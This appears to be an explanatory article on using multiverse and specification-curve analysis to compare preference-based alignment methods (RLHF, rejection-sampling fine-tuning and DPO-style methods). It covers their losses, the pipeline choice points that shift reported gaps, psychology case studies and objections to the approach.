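# Multiverse analysis for comparing preference-based alignment methods

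## The three families of methods and the choices around them

A language model trained only to predict text does not reliably give helpful or safe answers. Preference-based alignment is the training stage that addresses this. People, or another model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers then train the language model to give more answers like the preferred ones. The methods for doing this fall into three main families. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate reward model to score answers, then optimises the language model against those scores using fresh samples. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples several answers per prompt, keeps those the reward model scores highest, and trains the language model on them as ordinary fine-tuning examples. Direct preference methods train the language model on the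 preference pairs with a single loss and no separate reward model.

Research on these methods consists largely of comparisons. In a typical one, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the results against human-written summaries. Their paper, *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the best-known direct method (DPO). The DPO model had a win rate (the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one answer to another) of about 61%, compared with 57% for a model trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard RLHF algorithm. Another careful team making different but equally defensible choices might have found a different gap, or no DPO lead at all.

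The judge's prompt is one such choice. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries directly with PPO summaries in the same paper, DPO won 47% of comparisons under a simple GPT-4 prompt, 54% under a prompt that also asked about conciseness, and 58% with human judges. A small change in the judge's instructions turned a loss into a win. The human result is a good reason to trust the second prompt, but a team without a human study would have had little basis for choosing between the two. Other teams report gaps between DPO and RLHF algorithms in both directions. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found that a simple RLHF algorithm beat DPO on every dataset and model tested. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), DPO cut a toxicity score by 0.159 and an RLHF algorithm cut it by 0.020 on the same data.

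A multiverse analysis would run such a comparison under all defensible combinations of choices, or a planned sample of them, and report all the gaps. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) brought the technique from psychology into machine learning. In its first case study, conclusions about which optimiser is better depended heavily on the learning rate. Searches of the preprint literature in December 2026 found no published analysis that varies the main pipeline choices together across all three families of alignment method.

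Existing studies each vary some of these choices. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tested methods from all three families with three learning rates, three penalty strengths and three values of one method-specific setting, which gives 27 combinations per method. They used base models of only one size (two billion parameters) and presented results from only the best runs. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, varied model size, task, random seed and the way of updating the weights, but not learning rate or penalty strength. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) tested combinations of learning rate and penalty strength for DPO only, on five sizes of the Qwen3 model from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

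### The shared pipeline

Every method starts with a base model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the model on prompts paired with good answers so that it learns to follow instructions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain why developers train the model further. Good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer to imitate. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

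The third step is to collect preference pairs. In the standard procedure, the fine-tuned model produces two answers to each prompt and a person marks the better one. Many teams instead reuse a public dataset whose answers came from another model. Rafailov and colleagues did this for summarization, using human preferences between samples from a different, similarly trained model.

In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to answer $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and most methods discourage $\pi_\theta$ from moving too far from it.

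### RLHF

RLHF turns the pairs into a reward model $r_\phi(x, y)$, a network with weights $\phi$ that gives each answer a single number. The link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 means a coin flip, and a gap of 1 means about 73%. Fitting this model to the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ by maximum likelihood gives the reward-model loss:

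$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The loss depends only on differences between rewards. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same constant to every reward does not change the loss, so the absolute level of a reward score has no meaning.

The second stage optimises the language model against the frozen reward model:

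$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\bar r_\theta(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big]\qquad \bar r_\theta(x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r_\phi(x,y)$$

The first term is the average reward of answers that the model itself samples. The second term penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over answers has drifted from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly it does so. Without the penalty, training can push the model toward answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

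The algorithms in this family share a goal but differ in how they decide whether a sampled answer was better than expected. PPO treats each token as a separate action. A separate network, the critic, predicts the reward still to come from each partial answer, and PPO makes a token more likely if the result was better than predicted. PPO also clips each update, so once the ratio between a token's new and old probability leaves a narrow band around 1, pushing it further gains nothing. Training usually needs four models in memory at once: the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that much of this is unnecessary for a model that starts out well trained. In their runs, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average.

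Their preferred alternative is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which treats the whole answer as one action and has no critic. It samples $k$ answers to the same prompt and judges each against the average of the others, so the update follows

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $R$ is the reward with the KL penalty already subtracted and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Suppose three answers have $R$ values of 2, 1 and 0. The first beats the average of its rivals by 1.5, the second equals it, and the third falls 1.5 short. RLOO makes the first answer more likely and the third less likely in equal measure.

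Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also compares answers within a group and drops the critic. It subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 1.2, 0 and −1.2. The objective in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) keeps PPO's clipping. The KL penalty is in the loss rather than the reward, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the standard implementation. Two teams reporting "RLHF with β = 0.05" may therefore apply the penalty at different points.

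### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

This family needs the same reward model and does away with reinforcement learning. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, set out a version in three steps, which they repeat until the reward stops rising. The current model samples $K$ answers to each prompt in a batch. The reward model scores them, and a selection rule keeps the best:

$$y^\star(x) = \arg\max_{y_j \in \{y_1,\dots,y_K\}} r_\phi(x, y_j)$$

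The model then trains on the pairs $(x, y^\star)$ with the ordinary supervised loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x)$. For example, if three answers have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the model trains only on the first.

The method is attractive because it is simple. Only the ranking of answers matters, so the scale of the reward has no effect, and a team can run the three steps separately with one model in memory at a time. The main settings are $K$ and the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. A KL penalty is optional. Dong and colleagues add one by subtracting $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each reward before ranking. Ahmadian and colleagues object that the method wastes information because it learns nothing from the answers it discards, while RLOO learns from all $k$ samples. Spangher and colleagues tested a variant called best-of-N cloning and found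 it among the top performers, so discarding answers does not seem to have hurt performance much in their setting.

### Direct preference methods

DPO skips both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from the KL-penalised objective above by writing the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. Let $h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the model in training and under the reference model. Averaged over the preference pairs in $\mathcal{D}$, the loss is

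$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The logarithms $h(y_w)$ and $h(y_l)$ measure how much more likely the preferred and rejected answers have become since training began. The loss falls as $h(y_w)$ increases relative to $h(y_l)$. It has the same form as the reward-model loss, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward.

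β works here by deciding when a pair has had enough. Take a pair for which the difference between the two logarithms has reached 10. With β = 0.1 the argument of $\sigma$ is 1, the model already "predicts" the preference with 73% confidence, and the pair's weight in the next update has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27. With β = 0.01 the argument is 0.1 and the weight is still about 0.48, so training goes on separating the two answers almost as hard as at the start. A small β thus lets the model move further from the reference.

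Many variants change the loss. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, which draws the difference between the two logarithms towards a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from individual answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. *SimPO* (2024) introduced Simple Preference Optimization, which drops the reference model, scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, and requires the preferred answer to lead by a margin γ. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) also drops the reference model, and adds a preference term to the supervised fine-tuning loss so that one training stage covers both fine-tuning and preference learning. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, class all of these as offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset. DPO is usually trained this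 way too, but its loss doesn't require a fixed dataset, and Spangher and colleagues ran DPO on new preferences they collected during training.

### The choice points

A choice point is a step at which more than one option is defensible. A specification is a set of options, one for each choice point. Each specification yields one estimate of the method gap, which is the difference in score between two methods with everything else matched. The table lists the choice points in pipeline order.

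| Choice point | What a team decides | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Which base or fine-tuned model to begin from; it usually doubles as the reference model | All three families |
| Preference dataset | Whose comparisons, on which prompts, of which models' answers | All three; RLHF and rejection sampling use it through the reward model |
| Reward model | Its size, starting weights and training | RLHF and rejection sampling; direct methods only if it labels new pairs |
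| On-policy or offline data | Whether training answers come from the current model or a fixed dataset | A real choice for direct methods; the other two sample their own answers |
| Learning rate | The size of each update | All three |
| β | How strongly to hold the model to the reference | RLHF and most direct methods; optional in rejection sampling |
| Epochs | How many passes over the data, or rounds of sampling | All three |
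| Full or low-rank training | Whether to update all weights or only small added matrices (LoRA) | All three |
| Model size | The number of parameters | All three |
| Seed | The random numbers behind data order and initialisation | All three; also the sampled answers in RLHF and rejection sampling |
| Answer length | The limit on length, and any correction for it in training or scoring | All three |
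| Benchmark | Which prompts and which quality to test | All three |
| Judge | Which person or model compares answers, and with what instructions | All three, if the score is a win rate |

Some settings can't be matched across methods because they belong to only one, such as PPO's clipping band, the $K$ of rejection sampling or SimPO's γ. A fair comparison can only give each method a similar tuning budget, meaning the number of combinations of settings a team tries before it reports the best result. These budgets often differ. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) gives search ranges with 12 combinations for DPO and 36 for SimPO, because the SimPO search includes more learning rates and also varies γ.

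β is the most treacherous entry in the table, because the same symbol stands for different quantities. In *GAW-PO* (2026), β is 0.1 for DPO and 10 for SimPO. That looks like a hundredfold difference in strength. But DPO multiplies β by the log-probability of the whole answer, and SimPO multiplies it by the average per token. For an answer of 200 tokens, SimPO's 10 works out at 0.05 per unit of total log-probability, quite close to DPO's value. For IPO the same setup copies DPO's 0.1, since the original IPO paper has no recipe for language models, and there the number means a target of 5 for the difference between the two logarithms.

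Using the same β for every method can therefore put one of them at a disadvantage. Li's configuration lists β = 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO, and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. In SimPO, the argument of $\sigma$ reaches zero when the preferred response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected response's by γ/β. This ratio is 0.3 in *GAW-PO* and 5 in Li's runs, and ordinary text would hardly ever show a gap of 5. SimPO came last of 20 direct methods in Li's test at 1.5 billion parameters, but it is hard to know how much of that result is due to the method and how much to the setting.

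Choosing a learning rate is similarly difficult. *GAW-PO* trained SimPO at $2\times10^{-6}$, the rate most of the other methods used, because SimPO did not learn at its official rate of $1\times10^{-6}$ in that setup. KTO stayed at $1\times10^{-6}$ because higher rates degrade its training. A single shared rate would have handicapped either SimPO or KTO, though it would have been simple to describe.

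Choices further from the loss also matter. The starting checkpoint, for example, can change which method scores higher. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), PPO averages 4.94 and DPO 4.70 over eight kinds of task when both start from SmolLM-3B. When both start from Llama-3.2-3B, a model of about the same size, PPO averages 6.23 and DPO 6.45. These differences are small and may be partly noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives an idea of how much noise to expect. It repeated one training recipe and changed only the seed, which set the data order and the initial values of the low-rank matrices. The results varied about twice as much as the 3.4 percentage points of sampling error expected from a 1,000-item test.

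The leading method can depend on which quality the benchmark measures. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), DPO and KTO lead on factual accuracy, PPO and DPO on safety, and PPO on combining brevity with proactive answers. A team that tested only one of these qualities could have reported a clear winner.

### What changes between RLHF and DPO

A comparison labelled "RLHF versus DPO" usually changes several choice points at once. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, PPO trained on its own samples and had extra unlabelled prompts, while DPO learned from a fixed set of pairs with a β that the team had barely tuned. The four-point gap reflects the combined effect of these differences and the difference in loss.

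Li's study controls far more, running every method in the same code, on models from the same family, at the same learning rate. At 1.5 billion parameters, a GRPO variant scored 58.0% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, and DPO scored 49.1%. Li attributes the 8.9-point gap to online versus offline training. But the GRPO variant also ran with no KL penalty, while DPO ran with β = 0.1. The two methods also differ in their loss and computing time; the GRPO variant took about six times as long as plain supervised fine-tuning. To separate these effects, Li would have needed intermediate runs, such as DPO on fresh samples or the GRPO variant with a KL penalty.

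Spangher and colleagues come closer to one of those runs because their DPO is online. It was in the leading group, along with GRPO, a version of REINFORCE, and best-of-N cloning. This fits the idea that much of the usual gap is due to the source of the answers rather than the loss. The evidence is indirect, though, because they had no offline DPO run for comparison and their tasks were summarisation and dialogue, while Li's was mathematics.

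## How a multiverse analysis is done and what it can show

An intermediate run, such as DPO on fresh samples, can separate two causes of a gap, but a pipeline with thirteen choice points needs a more systematic method. Even two options at each point give 2¹³ = 8,192 specifications, and a team that varies one choice at a time will miss cases where one choice changes the effect of another. Most of the method of multiverse analysis comes from psychologists, who faced this problem earlier when analysing surveys and experiments. In that work, running another specification takes a second of computing rather than a training run.

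### From one data set to many

Steegen et al. (2016) named multiverse analysis. They started from the observation that researchers partly construct the data they analyse, by deciding which participants to exclude, where to divide a scale into "high" and "low", and how to combine several questions into one score. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, describe such choices as often defensible but rarely backed by strong theory. A result that rests on arbitrary choices is itself partly arbitrary, and a reader who sees only one result can't tell how much it depends on those choices.

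Steegen et al. used as their test case a 2013 study by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius of whether fertility during the menstrual cycle affects women's religiosity and politics. In the first experiment, with 275 women, the effect on religiosity ran in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.012). Steegen et al. listed five steps at which the team could have prepared the data differently. Published papers contained five ways of dividing cycle days into high and low fertility. Women could be sorted into single and committed in three ways, because one answer on the questionnaire ("dating or involved with only one partner") fits either group. The other steps were estimating the date of the next period and deciding whether to exclude women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates. Where possible, Steegen et al. took the alternatives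 from the original team's publications, which made the alternatives hard to dismiss as unreasonable.

These options give 180 combinations, of which 60 are inconsistent. For instance, an analyst would not exclude women by the cycle length they reported and then use a different, computed length to estimate the date of their next period. The effect on religiosity was significant in only 7 of the remaining 120 data sets.

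A second experiment, with 502 women, gave 210 data sets and less clear results. The effect was significant in 42% of the data sets for religiosity, 49% for social attitudes, 46% for voting and 57% for political donations. Steegen et al. arranged the p-values in a grid to find which choices mattered. For social attitudes, the result depended largely on how the analyst classified the women who gave the ambiguous answer. A better-worded question would have removed that choice and cut the number of data sets by two thirds. Steegen et al. call this "deflating" the multiverse and consider it one of the main uses of the method.

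A multiverse analysis, as they describe it, gives no single measure of the evidence and no threshold for calling an effect robust, although they suggest averaging the p-values as a first step toward a summary. They varied only how the data were prepared and left others to add the choice of statistical model. In their view, a multiverse analysis is still useful when a study is preregistered, because a team that fixes its choices in advance can't pick them by their results but still sees the result of only one set of choices.

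### Listing and plotting the specifications

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) turned the idea into a procedure that ends with a formal test. They published the journal version in 2020 as *Specification curve analysis*, but the figures below come from the 2015 working paper.

An analyst first writes down every decision needed to get from the hypothesis to an estimate, lists the reasonable options for each, and forms all the combinations. Each combination is a specification, and it stays on the list if it tests the theory in question, is statistically valid, and does not duplicate another. For example, log(*x* + 1) and log(*x* + 1.1) are both valid, but an analyst should include only one of them. If the list is too long to run in full, the analyst can run a random sample of it.

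Their main example was a claim by Jung and colleagues (2014) that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. The journal that published the claim also printed four critical letters proposing different analyses under which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues arrived at 1,728 specifications. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, list the options that produce this number: three treatments of the deadliest storms, four of the most destructive ones, two measures of femininity, two regression models, two scales for damage, six forms of the prediction and three ways of controlling for the year. Choosing these options required judgement throughout. For example, Simonsohn and colleagues left out tropical storms, which would have more than doubled the sample, reasoning that most studies cannot add data so easily.

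In the second step, the analyst estimates the effect under every specification and plots the results from smallest to largest. A grid below the curve has a row for each option and a dot wherever a specification uses it, so readers can see which options go with high or low estimates. The hurricane estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Almost all had the predicted sign, but only 37 of the 1,728 were significant at the 5% level. Only combinations of several options, such as leaving out the year and using the logarithm of damage, gave a negative estimate.

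### Testing the curve as a whole

The plot alone can make the evidence look stronger than it is. About 99% of the hurricane estimates agree in sign, but they are all based on the same storms. If the feminine-named storms happened to be a little deadlier by chance, nearly every specification would show a difference in that direction.

The third step therefore compares the curve with curves from data with no effect. For the hurricanes, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled only the column of names, so that each storm received another storm's name at random. Any remaining link between names and deaths was then accidental. They repeated the shuffle 500 times and ran all 1,728 specifications each time. Because every specification uses the same shuffled data, the shuffled curves contain the same overlap between specifications as the real one.

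Shuffling is valid when any unit could have received any label, as in a randomised experiment. For other data, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, or drawing rows from the data at random with replacement. The analyst must first make the null hypothesis true in the data, for example by subtracting each specification's estimated effect from the outcome. Re-estimating every specification on many such samples then shows, as shuffling does, what curves look like when there is no effect.

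To compare whole curves, the analyst reduces each to a number. Let $\hat g_1,\dots,\hat g_K$ be the estimates from $K$ specifications, and call the sign that most of them share the dominant sign. Simonsohn and colleagues use three joint test statistics:

$$T_1=\operatorname{median}_k\,\hat g_k \qquad T_2=\frac{\#\{k:\hat g_k \text{ has the dominant sign}\}}{K}$$

$$T_3=\frac{\#\{k:\hat g_k \text{ has the dominant sign and } p_k<0.05\}}{K}$$

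The p-value for each statistic is the proportion of shuffled data sets that give a value at least as extreme as the real one, with ties counting half. In the hurricane case, 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets produced at least 37 significant results, so p = 0.85 for $T_3$.

Their second example was a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who sent employers fictitious CVs, some under distinctively Black names. Applicants with those names received fewer calls back and gained less from a better CV. Combining three samples (everyone, men, women), two regression models and fifteen measures of CV quality gave 90 specifications for each finding.

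| Finding | Specifications | Median estimate | With the predicted sign | Predicted sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1,728 | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 (p = 0.156) | 37 (p = 0.850) |
| Black names receive fewer calls | 90 | 3.1 points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 (p < 0.002) |
| Black names gain less from a better CV | 90 | 2.0 points less (p = 0.030) | 79 (p = 0.130) | 13 (p = 0.162) |

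The evidence for fewer calls is strong, the evidence about better CVs is weak, and the hurricane results look like what chance would produce. One finding has a p-value of 0.125 even though all 90 specifications agree on its sign. Since ties count half, about a quarter of the shuffled data sets must also have given 90 estimates of the same sign. Agreement between nearly identical specifications is weak evidence. For the same reason, an alignment method's wins in all of a dozen settings are weak evidence if those settings share their training data, test prompts and judge.

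The joint test can keep false positives near the intended rate even when the individual tests produce far too many. In a simulation for the 2020 version, Simonsohn and colleagues generated data with no effect and analysed them with a regression model whose assumptions did not hold. Each of the five specifications gave a false positive more than 40% of the time. The joint tests, which relied on bootstrapping, stayed at or just above the intended 5%.

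### A small example with invented numbers

Suppose a team compares two training methods, A and B, on five datasets. The team could use a high or low learning rate, a small or large β, and a plain or detailed prompt for the judge, which gives eight possible specifications. It runs both methods on every dataset under all eight. The table shows A's lead over B in win rate, in percentage points, averaged over the datasets and sorted as in a specification curve. All the numbers are invented.

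| A's lead | Learning rate | β | Judge's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | high | small | detailed |
| 4.5 | high | small | plain |
| 3.5 | high | large | detailed |
| 2.5 | high | large | plain |
| 1.5 | low | large | detailed |
| 0.5 | low | large | plain |
| −0.5 | low | small | detailed |
| −1.5 | low | small | plain |

The median is 2.0 points, halfway between 2.5 and 1.5. A leads in six of the eight specifications, or 75%. A team that happened to use the specification in the top row would report a clear win for A, while a team that used the one in the bottom row would report a small loss for A.

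A test needs the results for each dataset. Suppose A leads by 5, 3, 2 and 1 points on four of the datasets and trails by 1 on the fifth, averaged over the eight specifications. For simplicity, suppose also that each specification shifts all five figures by the same amount, so the specification in the top row adds 3.5 points to each.

If the two methods are equally good, the labels A and B are interchangeable on any dataset. A sign-flip test swaps them, which reverses the sign of that dataset's lead under all eight specifications at once. Five datasets allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of swaps, including no swap. Because the specifications' shifts are symmetrical around zero, the median after any pattern is the average of the five figures with their new signs. The median is at least 2 points in either direction when those figures add up to 10 or more in absolute value. That happens in 6 of the 32 patterns,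 so p = 0.19, counting ties in full, as is usual in a small exact test.

The share of specifications with the same sign is even less informative. At least six of the eight specifications agree in sign in 26 of the 32 patterns, which gives p = 0.81. Treating the specifications as eight coin tosses would give p = 0.29.

With five datasets, the smallest p-value a two-sided sign-flip test can give is 2/32, or about 0.06. No single specification can reach 0.05, so the third statistic is always zero here. The joint test has the same minimum p-value. Adding a sixth dataset would lower it to about 0.03, but adding more specifications would not change it. The test must be adapted somewhat for trained language models, since the independent unit might be a dataset, a training seed or a prompt.

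### The method in machine learning

Machine learning researchers ran a similar kind of comparison before the field used the term "multiverse analysis". In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018) retested several generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by training one network to fool another. Researchers who introduced new variants had regularly reported improvements over older ones. When Lucic and colleagues gave every variant a large search over settings and several random restarts, most reached similar scores and none consistently beat the original design, so much of the reported progress could have come from tuning.

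*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* adapts multiverse analysis to training runs, where many settings are continuous and nobody can run every specification. The procedure starts with runs at a spread of settings and fits a Gaussian process to the results, a statistical model that predicts the outcome at untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The next batch of runs goes where it should most reduce the total uncertainty, whereas ordinary tuning concentrates runs where the score already looks high. The paper compares the two approaches in a small demonstration on a simple classifier, with 23 additional runs for each. The search for the best score suggested one good region of settings. The exploratory search found that this region was part of a long plateau, along which the two settings could vary as long as they changed together.

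The first case study concerned a disputed claim about optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates. Wilson and colleagues (2017) had reported that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum beats adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step separately for each weight. Two later replications found that this advantage disappeared after tuning ε, a small constant in Adam that most people leave at its default value. The multiverse analysis covered learning rates from 0.0001 to 1 and values of ε from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴. It compared the two optimisers at 96 combinations of these settings, using an image classifier (VGG-16) trained for 300 passes over a dataset of small images. SGD did better over a broad middle range of learning rates that began at about 0.001. Adam did better below that range and, with more uncertainty, at the highest rates. The learning rate accounted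 for about 99% of the variation in the gap between the optimisers, and ε for almost none.

At each point in this design, both optimisers used the same learning rate. Practitioners usually give Adam a lower rate than SGD, so SGD's lead in the middle range may be partly due to Adam's rate being too high. The paper concludes that the choice of optimiser may make little difference once the learning rate is suitable. The finding that the ranking depends on the learning rate is sound, but the size of the region where SGD leads is weak evidence of which optimiser is better. A comparison of DPO and SimPO at equal values of β would have the same weakness.

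The second case study examined batch size, the number of examples used for each weight update. Several teams had reported that models trained with large batches do worse on new data, and others had reported ways to avoid this. The analysis varied batch size from 16 to 8,192 and the learning rate from 0.0001 to about 0.3, across three network designs and three image datasets. On two of the datasets, with all three designs, accuracy stayed high as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. After accounting for this, the paper found no consistent penalty for large batches. A team that increased the batch size but kept the learning rate fixed would have seen a penalty and might have attributed it to batch size alone.

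The evidence for the second result is weaker than for the first. The analysis excluded 124 of 224 runs because they failed to converge or did not reach 99% accuracy on their training data. No model learned anything useful on the third dataset. The formal comparison favoured an interaction between batch size and learning rate by less than 2 to 1, or about 3 to 1 with the third dataset left out. The plateau is more convincing than those odds because it appears for every network design on both of the other datasets. The project took 1,138 hours of GPU time and cost about $775, far less than a comparable study of large language models would.

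### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that the list of specifications is itself a choice. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman give an example in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*. Orben and Przybylski (2019) ran a specification curve on three data sets and concluded that digital technology has at most a small association with teenagers' well-being. Twenge and colleagues (2022) disagreed with some of the choices, ran their own curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative association for girls and social media. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* replies that choosing which settings to vary, and over what range, is more principled than choosing single values and makes the assumptions explicit. Simonsohn and colleagues add that a researcher can preregister the list, and that cherry-picking a whole family of analyses is harder to hide. These replies address cherry-picking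 but don't guarantee that honest analysts will agree. In the dispute over teenagers, the two curves at least showed that the disagreement was about what to measure and in whom.

A related objection is that the curve counts a poor option as heavily as a good one. If the team in the invented example adds a third, very low learning rate that gives the same results as the low one, there are twelve specifications and the median lead falls from 2.0 points to 1.0, without any new information about A or B. This is why there is a rule against redundant specifications. Invalid specifications can also distort the summary. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) ran 3.6 billion specifications of well-known analyses in political science and concluded that the field's results lack robustness. As Linde and colleagues recount, Auspurg (2025) objected that many of these specifications violated the assumptions of the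 regressions, and the estimates became more stable after she removed most of the unjustified ones. Steegen et al. accept that some options may be better than others, and say that variation across the alternatives is uninformative when one option is clearly the most appropriate. An analyst can also weight the options by plausibility, but the weights are then another choice to defend.

If weak specifications dilute the curve, someone who wants a null result could add them until a real effect disappears. *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien, 2019) gives a detailed case. Bryan and co-workers had found that asking people about "being a voter" instead of "voting" raised turnout. Gerber and colleagues twice reported that the effect failed to replicate. Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the data from the second attempt with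 270 specifications that they considered reasonable. The median effect was 3.6 percentage points, and 51% of the specifications were significant. They then added 930 that they considered less defensible but reflected Gerber's choices. Some of these had very many overlapping control variables, and some included people surveyed on election day who might already have voted.

The median fell to 2.9 points and the share of significant results to 42%. The joint tests still rejected the null hypothesis, with p-values of 0.024 for the median and 0.034 for the number of significant results, even though the compilers of the final list thought more than three quarters of its specifications were weak. Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that they were defending their own finding. They also used one-tailed tests, and the journal later attached a correction to the article. Their case also shows that the danger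 of hiding a real effect was greater without a curve, since Gerber's team had reported several specifications that all had the same unusual set of controls. A curve could still hide an effect if enough of its specifications were incapable of detecting one. In alignment research, a learning rate so low that neither method moves away from the starting checkpoint will give a gap near zero even if one method is better.

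Specifications are also not independent draws from a population of analyses. Rohrer and colleagues warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers take the most frequent result in a multiverse to be the most likely one. The frequency depends on how many options the analyst listed at each step, and the overlap between specifications makes the results look more certain than they are. The joint test avoids part of this problem because every shuffled curve contains the same overlap, but the spread of a curve is still not a confidence interval. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, make this distinction explicit by representing each specification as a probability distribution for the quantity of interest instead of a single estimate, then measuring the distances between these distributions. Two specifications that both give a gap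 of 2 points are far apart by this measure if one is precise and the other is very uncertain, whereas a standard curve puts them side by side.

Their construction requires all specifications to estimate the same quantity or comparable ones, a condition that matters for any multiverse used to draw conclusions. Rohrer and colleagues note that different research questions need not have the same answer, so a curve that mixes them exaggerates the uncertainty about each. Comparisons of alignment methods therefore need separate curves for factual accuracy and safety.

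### One pooled estimate or a map of the choices

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a finished curve. Linde and colleagues distinguish an estimate-centred view, in which the estimates are meaningful as a collection and can be summarised by a median, a range or the proportion that are significant, from a specification-centred view, in which each estimate is meaningful only together with the choices that produced it. A review they cite, Modrák (2026), found that about a quarter of published multiverse analyses take the estimate-centred view. Simonsohn and colleagues wanted both a joint test and a way to identify the consequential decisions. Linde and colleagues favour the specification-centred view and argue that a bare distribution of estimates is too easily used to attack a whole field.

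Rohrer and colleagues, including Gelman, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, judge a multiverse analysis by its purpose. They describe the 2016 multiverse as mainly a tool for criticising a published study, since it showed what the original team could plausibly have reported. Rohrer had used a specification curve to persuade readers that birth order has little effect on personality, and this can work when nearly all the results agree. They have the most doubts about using multiverses for inference, where the analyst is unsure how to analyse the data and wants to use the curve to decide. They still consider the method valuable but advise against taking it too seriously.

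For comparing training methods, a map of which method performs better under which conditions seems more useful than the pooled estimate. A team choosing between DPO and PPO has usually settled on a model size and often on a dataset, so it gains more from knowing which conditions change the ranking than from a median over conditions it will never use. The pooled test has a narrower use in checking whether there is any consistent difference to explain.

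Drawing the map requires a measure of how much each choice matters. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, propose one called DECIDE, which compares specifications that differ in a single decision. Write $f(c,b)$ for the result when the decision in question takes option $c$ and all the others take the combination $b$. In its standard form, with averages and variances, the method gives two numbers:

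$$\text{total}=\operatorname{mean}_b\big[\operatorname{Var}_c f(c,b)\big] \qquad \text{main}=\operatorname{Var}_c\big[\operatorname{mean}_b f(c,b)\big]$$

A decision's total effect measures how much the result changes when only that decision changes, averaged over all settings of the others. Its main effect averages the results over the other decisions first, so it includes only the part of the decision's influence that doesn't depend on them. The difference between the two effects comes from interactions between decisions. Divided by the variance of all the results, the two effects are equivalent to Sobol' indices, a standard tool of sensitivity analysis.

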